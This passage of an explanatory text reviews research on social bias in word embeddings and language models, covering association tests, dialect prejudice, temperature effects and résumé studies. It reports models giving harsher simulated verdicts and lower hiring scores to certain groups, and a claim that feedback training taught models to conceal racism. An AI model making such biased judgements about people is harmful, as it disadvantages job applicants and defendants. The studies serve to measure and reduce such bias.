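| bee | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| flea | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |

The flowers' associations add up to 0.88 and the insects' to −1.20, so the test statistic is 2.08. The averages are 0.44 and −0.60, a difference of 1.04. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four values, about 0.616, gives an effect size of about 1.69.

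To test whether chance could produce such a result, a program divides the same target words into two equal sets in every possible way and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger statistic than the original division does. Four words allow only six divisions. None of them gives a statistic above 2.08, but a random division would match the original a sixth of the time, so four words can never give strong evidence. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 divisions, and two sets of 25 allow about 10^14.

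The effect size is at most 2, which it reaches when all the words in X have one value and all the words in Y have another. In IAT studies, the subjects are people rather than words, and the effect size measures differences in their reaction times. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two effect sizes directly.

### Flowers, names and careers

Caliskan and colleagues used an existing embedding, built with a method called GloVe from 840 billion tokens of web text, and took their word lists from earlier studies of people. They repeated the tests on vectors that another method, word2vec, had produced from about 100 billion tokens of Google News. In each row of the table, a positive number means that the first group is associated with the first attribute.

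| Groups of words | Attributes | Effect size, web text | Effect size, news text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments or weapons | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American or African American names | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same, with names from a hiring experiment | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.24 |
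| The same, with fewer attribute words | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male or female names | Career or family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics or arts | Male or female | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science or arts | Male or female | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental or physical disease | Temporary or permanent | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young or old people's names | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All ten results on web text were statistically significant, as were nine of the ten on news text. The embedding learned to associate insects with unpleasant words and European American names with pleasant words by the same process. In the hiring experiment, economists answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview.

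Results on the tests with names differed most between the two embeddings. Rare names appear less often in the smaller news corpus, which makes their vectors less reliable. Newspapers may also write about people differently from the web as a whole, and the comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

Caliskan and colleagues also measured how much closer each of 50 occupation words was to female words than to male ones. This difference had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. For names that both men and women use, the correlation with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84. A high correlation means that the association rises almost in step with the real share of women, but it does not show that the association has the right strength, because doubling every difference would leave the correlation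 unchanged.

Caliskan and colleagues suggest that people, too, might acquire biases just by learning a language. Their results fit this idea but do not favour it over the alternatives. If people learned a prejudice from their families or from television and then expressed it in their writing, an embedding trained on that writing would show the same associations.

### Analogies, and why counting words is not enough

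Differences between vectors can also encode relationships. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as that between "king" and "queen", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to …" by arithmetic. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the same arithmetic on the Google News vectors also gave the analogy in its title.

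A program generated pairs of words that differ as "she" differs from "he", and ten online workers in the United States were asked about each pair. At least half of them judged pairs such as sewing and carpentry, or nurse and surgeon, to reflect a stereotype. Other pairs, such as queen and king, were appropriate. These are selected examples, and an analogy search always returns the nearest available word, even when nothing fits well. A striking analogy is therefore weaker evidence than a test on a whole list of words.

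Bolukbasi and colleagues also explain why counting word pairs can mislead. "Male nurse" is several times as common in text as "female nurse" because writers tend to mention a nurse's sex when it is unexpected. Nursing would look like a male occupation by that count, but the vector for "nurse" is closer to female words. The vector depends on all the contexts in which "nurse" appears, and these resemble the contexts of female words more than those of male words. Deleting every instance of "female nurse" would therefore remove little of the evidence that associates nurses with women.

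Associations also form between words that do not name a sex. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of that difference to the female associations of both words. The figure was −1% for "pitcher", which is close to "softball" because pitchers play it. Editing gender out of the vectors requires dealing with these indirect links as well as the direct ones.

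### When an association is accurate

Some people object that associating nurses with women isn't a bias, because most nurses are women. Caliskan and colleagues partly agree. They call the association "veridical" (true to the facts) because it matches occupation figures, and a model without such information would interpret text less well.

A true frequency can still lead to wrong conclusions if it is applied in reverse. Suppose a group of 1,000 workers includes 500 women and 20 nurses, and 18 of the nurses are women. Then 90% of the nurses are women, but only 3.6% of the women are nurses. A program that learned the first percentage and guessed "nurse" whenever it read about a woman would be wrong 96% of the time.

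Using the share of women in an occupation to judge an individual can cause more mistakes about one sex than the other. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate rendered two Turkish sentences with this pronoun as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." If 60% of doctors were men, a program that always chose "he" would be right more often than one that always chose "she", but all of its mistakes would be about women. In hiring, the share of women in an occupation does not show how well a particular applicant would do the job. That share may also partly result from earlier discrimination, in which case a program that favours the more common sex helps to keep the share as it is.

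Other associations do not reflect facts. No statistic could show that the name Lakisha is less pleasant than the name Emily, so a model that associates the names this way cannot be defended as merely accurate. Preferring flowers to insects has no factual basis either, but that preference does not keep people from getting job interviews, as a bias against names can.

Even where a fact exists, text is an unreliable record of it, as the example of male nurses shows, so a word association can reflect what people write and still be inaccurate.

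### How much depends on the word lists

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises studies of this kind for using short word lists and for often omitting neutral words for comparison. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) raises the related question of whether a score would still be significant given that the researchers could have chosen other words.

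The choice of words can change the effect size considerably. In the four-word example, it falls from 1.69 to 0.54 if "butterfly" replaces "flea" and has the same vector as "rose". The list of 25 "insects" that Caliskan and colleagues took from the original IAT study includes bedbugs, cockroaches and maggots but no butterflies. The permutation test cannot reveal the effect of this choice, because it only regroups the words already chosen.

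The result on disease may have a similar explanation. The list of words for "temporary" includes "unstable", and the list for "permanent" includes "chronic". Writers often describe moods as "unstable" and physical illnesses as "chronic", so these two words could account for part of the effect.

Scores are also hard to interpret without neutral words. Two groups of names could both be closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones and still produce a large effect size, because the test measures only the difference between the groups. The pattern for occupations is better supported than the results of the tests with eight names, because it covers 50 words and the two embeddings gave similar results for them, with a correlation of 0.88.

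### Models that pass direct tests

Chatbots are harder to test in this way. A chatbot's vector for a word changes with the sentence, and many companies do not release these vectors. Developers also train chatbots after pretraining to avoid prejudiced answers, so a model's responses may not be predictable from its vectors.

GPT-4 did well when researchers tested it for bias directly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked it questions it did not have enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough. In 98% of cases, it correctly answered that there was not enough information.

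They then turned the IAT into a prompt. The model receives a mixed list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and has to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

bias = [share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype] + [share of Ben's words that fit it] − 1,

which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. In one run, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after 14 school subjects. Five of the seven subjects it gave to girls were humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

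Bai and colleagues tested eight chat models on 21 stereotypes and found significant associations for 19, with the strongest effects for race. The models associated gay people with positive words, so not every association disadvantaged the marginalised group. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four models from the Llama family. Developers have since replaced all eight.

These scores probably overstate the strength of the associations. The prompt does not allow the answer "neither", so a slight preference can push every answer in the same direction. The words also fall into two categories, so a model might process the task as a sorting puzzle.

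Bai and colleagues studied decisions that are closer to practical use. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It was more likely to recommend Ben for the management workshop. It was also more likely to recommend applicants with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and those with Caucasian names for supervisor positions. Questions about one person at a time produced less bias. For example, when asked whether a female student should study science, GPT-4 answered yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities.

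GPT-4 tended to make more biased decisions when its word associations were stronger. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at an association score of 1 as at a score of 0, so a 50% chance at 0 would be a 73% chance at 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices may have influenced its decisions. The researchers had also designed the decision tasks to match the word lists.

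Training against prejudiced answers may even strengthen some of these associations. Sun, Mao and colleagues found in *Aligned but Blind* that models trained this way were less likely than models without such training to represent "black" and "white" internally as races when the context was ambiguous. If a model does not represent a question as being about race, its training to avoid racist answers may have no effect.

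### Reasoning models

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used the length of this reasoning in place of a person's reaction time. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

In each trial, they told a model which pairing to use and gave it a single word to classify, such as "Steve". Some trials paired men with "career" and women with "family", for example, and others reversed the pairing. In their illustration, the model used 64 reasoning tokens to put "Steve" under "career" and 192 to put it under "family". They ran the ten tests that Caliskan and colleagues had used, with 20 wordings of the prompt.

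Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used significantly more tokens in most of the tests for pairings that went against the usual association. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, November 2026), an account of the research, compares this to the way people slow down on the IAT. The instructions dictated the answer, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the difference.

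However, the number of reasoning tokens may reflect more than the pairing's difficulty for the model. The model may also have written more to check that it had understood an unusual instruction. The fifth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed the reverse pattern in tests of race and gender. Lee and Lai think this is probably because its safety training led it to flag or reject some of the stereotyped pairings. If so, objections to a task can also lengthen the reasoning.

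Reasoning can also change a model's answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave models Bai and colleagues' word test with and without reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times. The table shows the average bias scores.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
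| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The clearest evidence that reasoning can lower the score comes from Claude, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning. The small changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant, so reasoning does not reduce the measured bias in every model.

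The models also associated words unconnected to social groups with negative or positive terms. For example, people mostly use the neutral word "cause" about bad things, such as damage, and tend to use "restore" about good things, such as health. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations, so it does not seem to weaken word associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it instead gives a model a chance to apply what it learned about acceptable answers during training.

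The differences between stereotypes fit that explanation. Reasoning had the largest effect on associations between race and guilt, which most people would recognise as harmful. It had almost no effect on associations with skin tone, where the test used words such as "dark" and "light" that also have ordinary meanings. A model may therefore score lower because it recognises the stereotype, while the underlying association remains and affects tasks where the stereotype is less obvious. Apsel and Jones caution that a lower score on this test may not mean less bias elsewhere.

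### How output can be more skewed than the data

A model amplifies a bias if its output is more skewed than its training data. Fitting the data does not by itself cause this. Suppose that after a certain phrase, 70% of the training sentences continue with "he" and 30% with "she". If the model gives "he" a probability of p and "she" the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A program that draws words at random with these probabilities will also write "he" 70% of the time.

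Many programs do not draw words in that way. They use a setting called temperature, T, which controls how random the output is. The program divides each word's score by T before the softmax, so a word with the original probability pᵢ gets the new probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds of "he" against "she" to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, or about 84% to 16%.

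| Temperature | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

The model's weights and probabilities are the same in every row. Lower temperatures are popular because they make the output more predictable, but they do this by removing less common answers, including accurate ones.

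Classifiers and translation programs often behave as in the last row, because they have to give one answer and usually give the most likely one. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a study in which programs that label photographs showed a stronger gender bias than their training data.

A slight bias in word vectors can determine a ranking when the items are otherwise alike. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science students at a university whose directory has 127 pages, identical except for the students' names. If the program's word vectors place "John" even slightly closer to computing terms than "Mary", John's page will always appear above Mary's.

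Generalisation can also make a model's predictions for a particular word more skewed than its training data. In the earlier worked example, training on a sentence about a nurse also made "she" more likely for a caregiver. If the data had included some sentences about caregivers that used "she" and "he" equally often, but too few to correct this, the model would still have favoured "she" for caregivers.

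### Animal stories: amplification or skew?

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, studied which pronouns models give to talking animals. They asked six models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as "I must go to the river". The prompt did not indicate the animal's sex. They varied the animal, the place and the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. They compared these with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people had completed nearly the same story, always with the river as the place. The last column of the table leaves out characters without a gendered pronoun.

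| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
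| All six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The stories are clearly skewed. Walsh goes further in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), saying that the models amplify human biases. Whether they do depends on what the stories are compared with.

The models' gendered characters were more skewed towards males than those of the people in the survey. In the river stories, the fairest comparison, the models wrote about 11 male characters for every female one, while people wrote about three. But male characters made up a smaller share of the models' river stories than of people's. The models wrote fewer male and female characters and more neutral ones, and the drop was much steeper for female characters.

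The study does not show that the models amplified a bias in their training data, because nobody measured how often that data uses "he" and "she" for animals. The survey is not a substitute for that measurement, because its participants were readers of a data journalism site, while other people wrote most of the training text, for other purposes. Walsh had earlier examined 300 popular children's books and found that most kinds of animal were usually male, but cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. Those books are at most a small part of any model's training text.

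Low temperature is also unlikely to be the main cause. Finkley and colleagues ran four of the six models, all with a default temperature of 1, at settings from 0.75 to 1.25 and found no large differences between settings. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the skew must already be present in them. It could come from pretraining, later training or both. The two OpenAI models differed considerably, with 40% male characters for GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-5.1, but their pretraining data may have differed as well as their later training.

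Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers train models to prefer neutral language to avoid gender bias, and argue that this has nearly erased female characters. The differences between models give this only limited support. Olmo 3 used the most neutral language and had the largest feminine share among its gendered characters, close to that of the survey respondents. Mistral's model used the second most neutral language and had the smallest feminine share. Avoiding gendered pronouns can therefore hide a strong preference for male characters, but a model that avoids them does not always have that preference.

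## Bias when the group is not named

Many of the association tests in the previous section used the name of a social group or first names that stood for one. Developers can delete such words, and employers increasingly remove names from applications before a program scores them. But other details associated with a name, such as a language the person speaks, a club or a turn of phrase, remain in the document and can serve as proxies for the group.

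### How weak clues add up

One proxy on its own is often weak evidence, but several together can be strong. Bayes' rule shows why, and it is simplest when written in odds:

odds after three clues = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃.

Each r is the ratio of a clue's frequency inside the group to its frequency outside it. The formula applies when the clues are independent of each other both within the group and outside it. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and a résumé contains three details that are each three times as common among women as among men. The probability that a woman wrote it starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) and rises with each detail, to 75% (3 to 1), 90% (9 to 1) and then 96% (27 to 1).

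If an editor deleted one of the three details, the probability would only fall from 96% to 90%. For a group that makes up 9% of applicants, the same three details would give a probability of 73%. If the details always occurred together, they would count as one, and the probability in the first case would be 75% instead of 96%.

A network can do this calculation without containing Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each clue adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to a score. The yes-or-no predictor described earlier turns a score of 3.30 into a probability of 96%.

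Redacting an application changes the model's input but not its weights, so a proxy can still trigger any prejudice the model learned in training. Filtering changes the training data to try to prevent the model from learning the prejudice at all. Both methods can fail because the deleted words are correlated with words that remain. The model can infer the group from the rest of a redacted document, or infer the pattern from the rest of a filtered corpus, as it did in the grammar experiments. These are separate failures, so evidence that one occurs doesn't show that the other does.

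### Judging people by their dialect

A person's dialect can reveal their group, whatever they write about. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compares how language models respond to African American English and Standard American English. It adapts a method from the 1960s in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

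The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that the models gave to various adjectives as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers also ran the tests on about 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, which differ in topic as well, and got similar results.

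GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated the same five adjectives most strongly with African American English: dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant and lazy. For GPT-4, the top five were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's top five were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes triggered by dialect covert and those triggered by naming the group overt. In their comparison with surveys of Americans from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012, the covert stereotypes were closest to the 1933 results and the overt ones to the 2012 results.

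When matching speakers to jobs, the models also associated African American English most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard and singer, and least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs more strongly associated with the dialect tended to be less prestigious, although the strength of association explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

In a hypothetical trial, the only evidence given was a tweet by the defendant. The models preferred to convict 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. The rates mean little on their own, because a tweet is not evidence of a crime and the models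 preferred to convict most speakers of either dialect. The differences of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points measure an effect of the text, but they are weaker evidence of what a model would do with a full case file.

Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects and other deviations from the standard, and found that a general association between non-standard writing and bad qualities could not adequately explain the results. Single features of the dialect, such as "finna" for "about to" or the habitual "be", were enough to produce the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

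### What training on human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues examined how training on human feedback, such as people's choices between replies, affects the two kinds of stereotype. They compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5. The ratings in the table run from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top adjectives, group named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
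| Average rating, group named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Top adjectives, dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Average rating, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became much more positive, while the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. Among the other models, the larger ones processed African American English better and showed less overt but more covert prejudice.

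Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. A simpler explanation also fits their results, which is that training on prompts that name a group changes a model's predictions for similar prompts, but not for prompts as different as a tweet about a bad dream. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in ways other than feedback.

Hofmann and colleagues point to web text such as parodies of African American English as a source of the covert stereotypes. Data filters and human raters are more likely to catch open racism than these stereotypes, because people recognise it. Human feedback may also favour the mainstream dialect. Developers often use this feedback to train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's replies. *Rejected Dialects* reports that reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English than to matching texts in the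 mainstream dialect. The models also agreed with human preferences about four percentage points less often on the African American English texts. Training a chatbot with these scores would do little to remove a prejudice against the dialect.

### Later tests of dialect and accent

The newest model in that study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. In 2026, Abdullah and Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group expressing the same meaning in four varieties of English (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and the researchers measured how much weight the models gave to adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady". Across more than half a million scored observations, the study found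 that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

The earlier comparison could not show whether a model was reacting to race or prestige, because African American English differs from Standard American English in both its prestige and the race people associate with it. Abdullah and Orji therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which differ in prestige but not in the speakers' likely race. If only prestige mattered, a model should treat the two Nigerian varieties differently and judge Nigerian Standard English about as favourably as Standard American English.

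Abdullah, interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, explains that the bias lies in the probabilities of words and that ordinary tests of a model's output will not catch it. In practice, a shift in the probability of "reliable" affects a tenant only if it is large enough to change a score or a decision.

A speaker's accent can affect the score a model gives. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of Google and OpenAI models. When people with different accents read the same script aloud, the models gave Americans and Britons better scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers. The models may have scored the speakers on their accents, or they may have misrecognised some of the words. An applicant would get the lower score in either case, but better speech recognition would fix only the second problem.

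### Résumés without names

Employers remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination, so hiring is a natural place to test redaction. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 further versions of each by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, for a total of 4,100 résumés. The added details suggested one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders. Work experience and education stayed the same.

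One set of details for a Chinese man lists Mandarin, a robotics club, volunteer electronics repair and building computers. A set for a Malay woman lists Malay, traditional dance, teaching dance to children and performing at weddings.

The researchers first asked models to identify the applicant's group. They measured success with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model finds most members of a group and is usually right when it names that group. The models scored 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The researchers then removed the added details from the résumés one category at a time and tested Gemini 3 Flash again.

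| Details left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The list of languages did not help the model guess gender, but each further category made the guess more accurate, as in the Bayes example. For ethnicity, the languages were enough. The test does not show whether deleting them would hide an applicant's ethnicity, because the researchers always removed that category last. The model was never given a résumé that left out languages but still mentioned, for example, volunteering at a mosque.

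Tan and colleagues then tested whether the details changed hiring decisions by 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, the model chose between a résumé with the added section and the same résumé without it. In the other, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job.

Chinese men did best in both tests, with an average rank of 1.32 among the eight groups in direct comparisons and 2.25 in scoring. Indian applicants did worst in direct comparisons and Malay women did worst in scoring, both at about 6.6. The models agreed moderately to strongly on the order. The gaps were modest, with the best and worst groups differing on average by 6 to 7 percentage points, both in how often they won a comparison and how often they got a top score.

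Whether a résumé had the extra section mattered more than which group the section suggested. In direct comparisons, the average win rate for résumés with the section was about 10 percentage points away from an even split. Asking the models to explain their decisions first did not reliably reduce the gaps. The average gap rose slightly, with some models improving and others getting worse.

### Were the clues too obvious?

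Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the details from common and reductive stereotypes. Few real applicants fit a stereotype in their languages, club, volunteering and hobbies all at once. If three details were each only 1.2 times as common in one group, together they would shift even odds only to 1.73 to 1, a probability of 63%. The high F1 scores came from strong clues, so they probably overstate what models could infer from a typical redacted résumé. The researchers also warn that the gaps they found are not estimates of real rates of discrimination.

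This objection is weaker for ethnicity than for gender. A list of languages was enough to reveal ethnicity, and it is natural for a Tamil speaker to list Tamil on a résumé. The models could identify gender well only after seeing several stereotyped activities.

Some details could also be relevant to the job. For example, a recruiter might reasonably think that a robotics club shows technical interest. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups came in a similar order for jobs dominated by men, jobs dominated by women and mixed jobs. They also tested four models on résumés that differed only in the stated language. The version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four. None of the advertisements asked for a particular language, but a model might treat Mandarin as useful with customers because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese. The language test therefore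 rules out robotics as the explanation, but it cannot separate a preference for Chinese applicants from a preference for people who speak Mandarin.

### Two later résumé studies

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues looked for clues to gender and ethnicity in résumés written by language models, rather than choosing the clues by hand. They gave five models 30 real, anonymous job profiles from Germany and asked for a résumé for each, under 40 different names that were male or female and German or Turkish. They then deleted the names, replaced gendered German job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier to guess the gender and ethnicity of the deleted name using only which words each résumé contained.

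The classifier could reliably tell résumés written for men from those written for women. The models had used different words for each, though the words were neutral and similar in meaning. Ethnicity was much harder to identify. The gender result answers part of the objection to stereotyped clues, since the clues came from the models that wrote the résumés. But the classifier had been trained on résumés labelled by gender, and a hiring model without such training might not detect the same differences. The study also did not test hiring decisions.

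Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested résumés that included names. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, by changing the name, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive words. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men for every model in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between racial groups were less consistent across models.

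| Study | Source of the clues | Gender | Ethnicity or race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | Recovered; smaller gaps in outcomes | Recovered; larger, more consistent gaps |
| Leininger and colleagues | Word choice by the writing model | Recovered; outcomes not tested | Only weakly recovered; outcomes not tested |
| Keita and colleagues | Names, pronouns, affiliations, descriptions | Stated; consistent salary gap | Mostly recovered; inconsistent salary gaps |

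The studies differ on whether gender or ethnicity matters more, partly because their documents revealed different information. Tan and colleagues wrote ethnic clues into every marked résumé, while Leininger and colleagues changed only a name and then deleted it. Keita and colleagues used American groups, some older models and salary estimates, so their results need not match those from choices between candidates in Singapore.

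### Inferring a group without acting on it

A model that can identify a group does not necessarily treat it differently. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify applicants' groups. The models named the intended group for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants in 98.5% to 100% of answers, yet the salary gaps between races were inconsistent. In the Singapore study, models identified gender almost as well as ethnicity, but gender had a smaller effect. In direct comparisons, men did better than women among Chinese and Caucasian applicants and worse among Malay and Indian ones.

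Even when a model's decisions do depend on the group, the direction of the bias can vary. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic hiring prompts led models to favour Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

A model can also treat people differently without inferring their group. Dobson (2026), in *When 'I think' costs you*, reports that chatbots produced less polished workplace writing when the prompt used language more common among women. A chatbot might infer that the user is a woman and write a worse reply, or it might copy the tentative tone of the prompt. Women would get worse replies on average either way, but telling the chatbot that the user is a man would help only in the first case.

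Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest that dialect can also have a direct effect. If GPT-4 had inferred that the speaker was African American and then applied its overt associations, it should have favoured adjectives like "brilliant", but it favoured "suspicious". The dialect features may be linked directly to negative adjectives, or they may activate different associations with race than the group's name does.

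Keita and colleagues separated these routes by changing the group and the cue independently in 300 résumés. When the descriptive words stayed the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Using words such as "decisive" instead of words such as "empathetic" raised it in all eight cases. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap. Redacting them would leave the rest of the gap, because the descriptive words would still be there. Some of that remainder may reflect the words' ordinary meaning, since an employer could want a decisive manager of any gender.

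Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models preferred Standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal vectors while it runs, reduced this preference more than prompt instructions or fine-tuning did. The experiment examined the wording of replies, not judgements about the user.

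### Sentences without strong gender clues

Models can prefer one gender even when no single word in a sentence points to it. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, tested 28 models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and the same sentence with "she". They used word counts from the Pile to calculate, for each word w,

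δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he").

A value near zero means the word has no special link to either pronoun. They removed every pair containing a word whose δ was above 0.65 or below −0.65. They counted a model as fair on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

On short sentences that ChatGPT wrote for the test, the models were fair on only 9% to 41% of pairs. On sentences from two older tests about occupations, they were fair on anywhere from less than 5% to 44%. Bigger models were not consistently fairer. Belem and colleagues looked for hidden patterns in the sentences and found no obvious ones. They suggested that the behaviour may not be a simple effect of the training data.

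But the training data could produce it in several ways that their filter would miss. One is the overall frequency of the pronouns. PMI corrects for how common "he" and "she" are, so a word with δ = 0 can still appear more often with "he". If "he" were twice as common as "she" in the corpus, a model that matched the data perfectly would make "he" twice as likely beside such a word, and the test would count the model as unfair. This could help explain why every model favoured "he" by more than 40 percentage points in the occupation sentences, but not why some models, including several trained on the Pile, favoured "she" in the short sentences.

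Weak links could also add up, because the filter limits each word separately, not the whole sentence. Three words that each favour "he" by a factor of 1.2 would all pass, but together they would favour it by a factor of 1.73, enough to fail the fairness test. This is less likely in the short sentences, which have about five words. Two words could also suggest a gender together even if neither does alone, much as two code words revealed the label in the inference experiment described earlier.

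Some of the preferences may be accidents of a particular training run. Belem and colleagues compared versions of Pythia trained on data with and without duplicate documents. On the short sentences, removing duplicates lowered the 410-million-parameter model's fairness score by 17 points and raised the 70-million-parameter model's by about 7. On the same sentences, MPT 30B favoured "she" by 58 percentage points and Mixtral favoured "he" by 52. A stereotype shared across web text should push most models in the same direction, so these opposite preferences probably depend on details of each model's data and training that could not be found with a list of gendered words.

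## Balancing labelled data and editing word vectors

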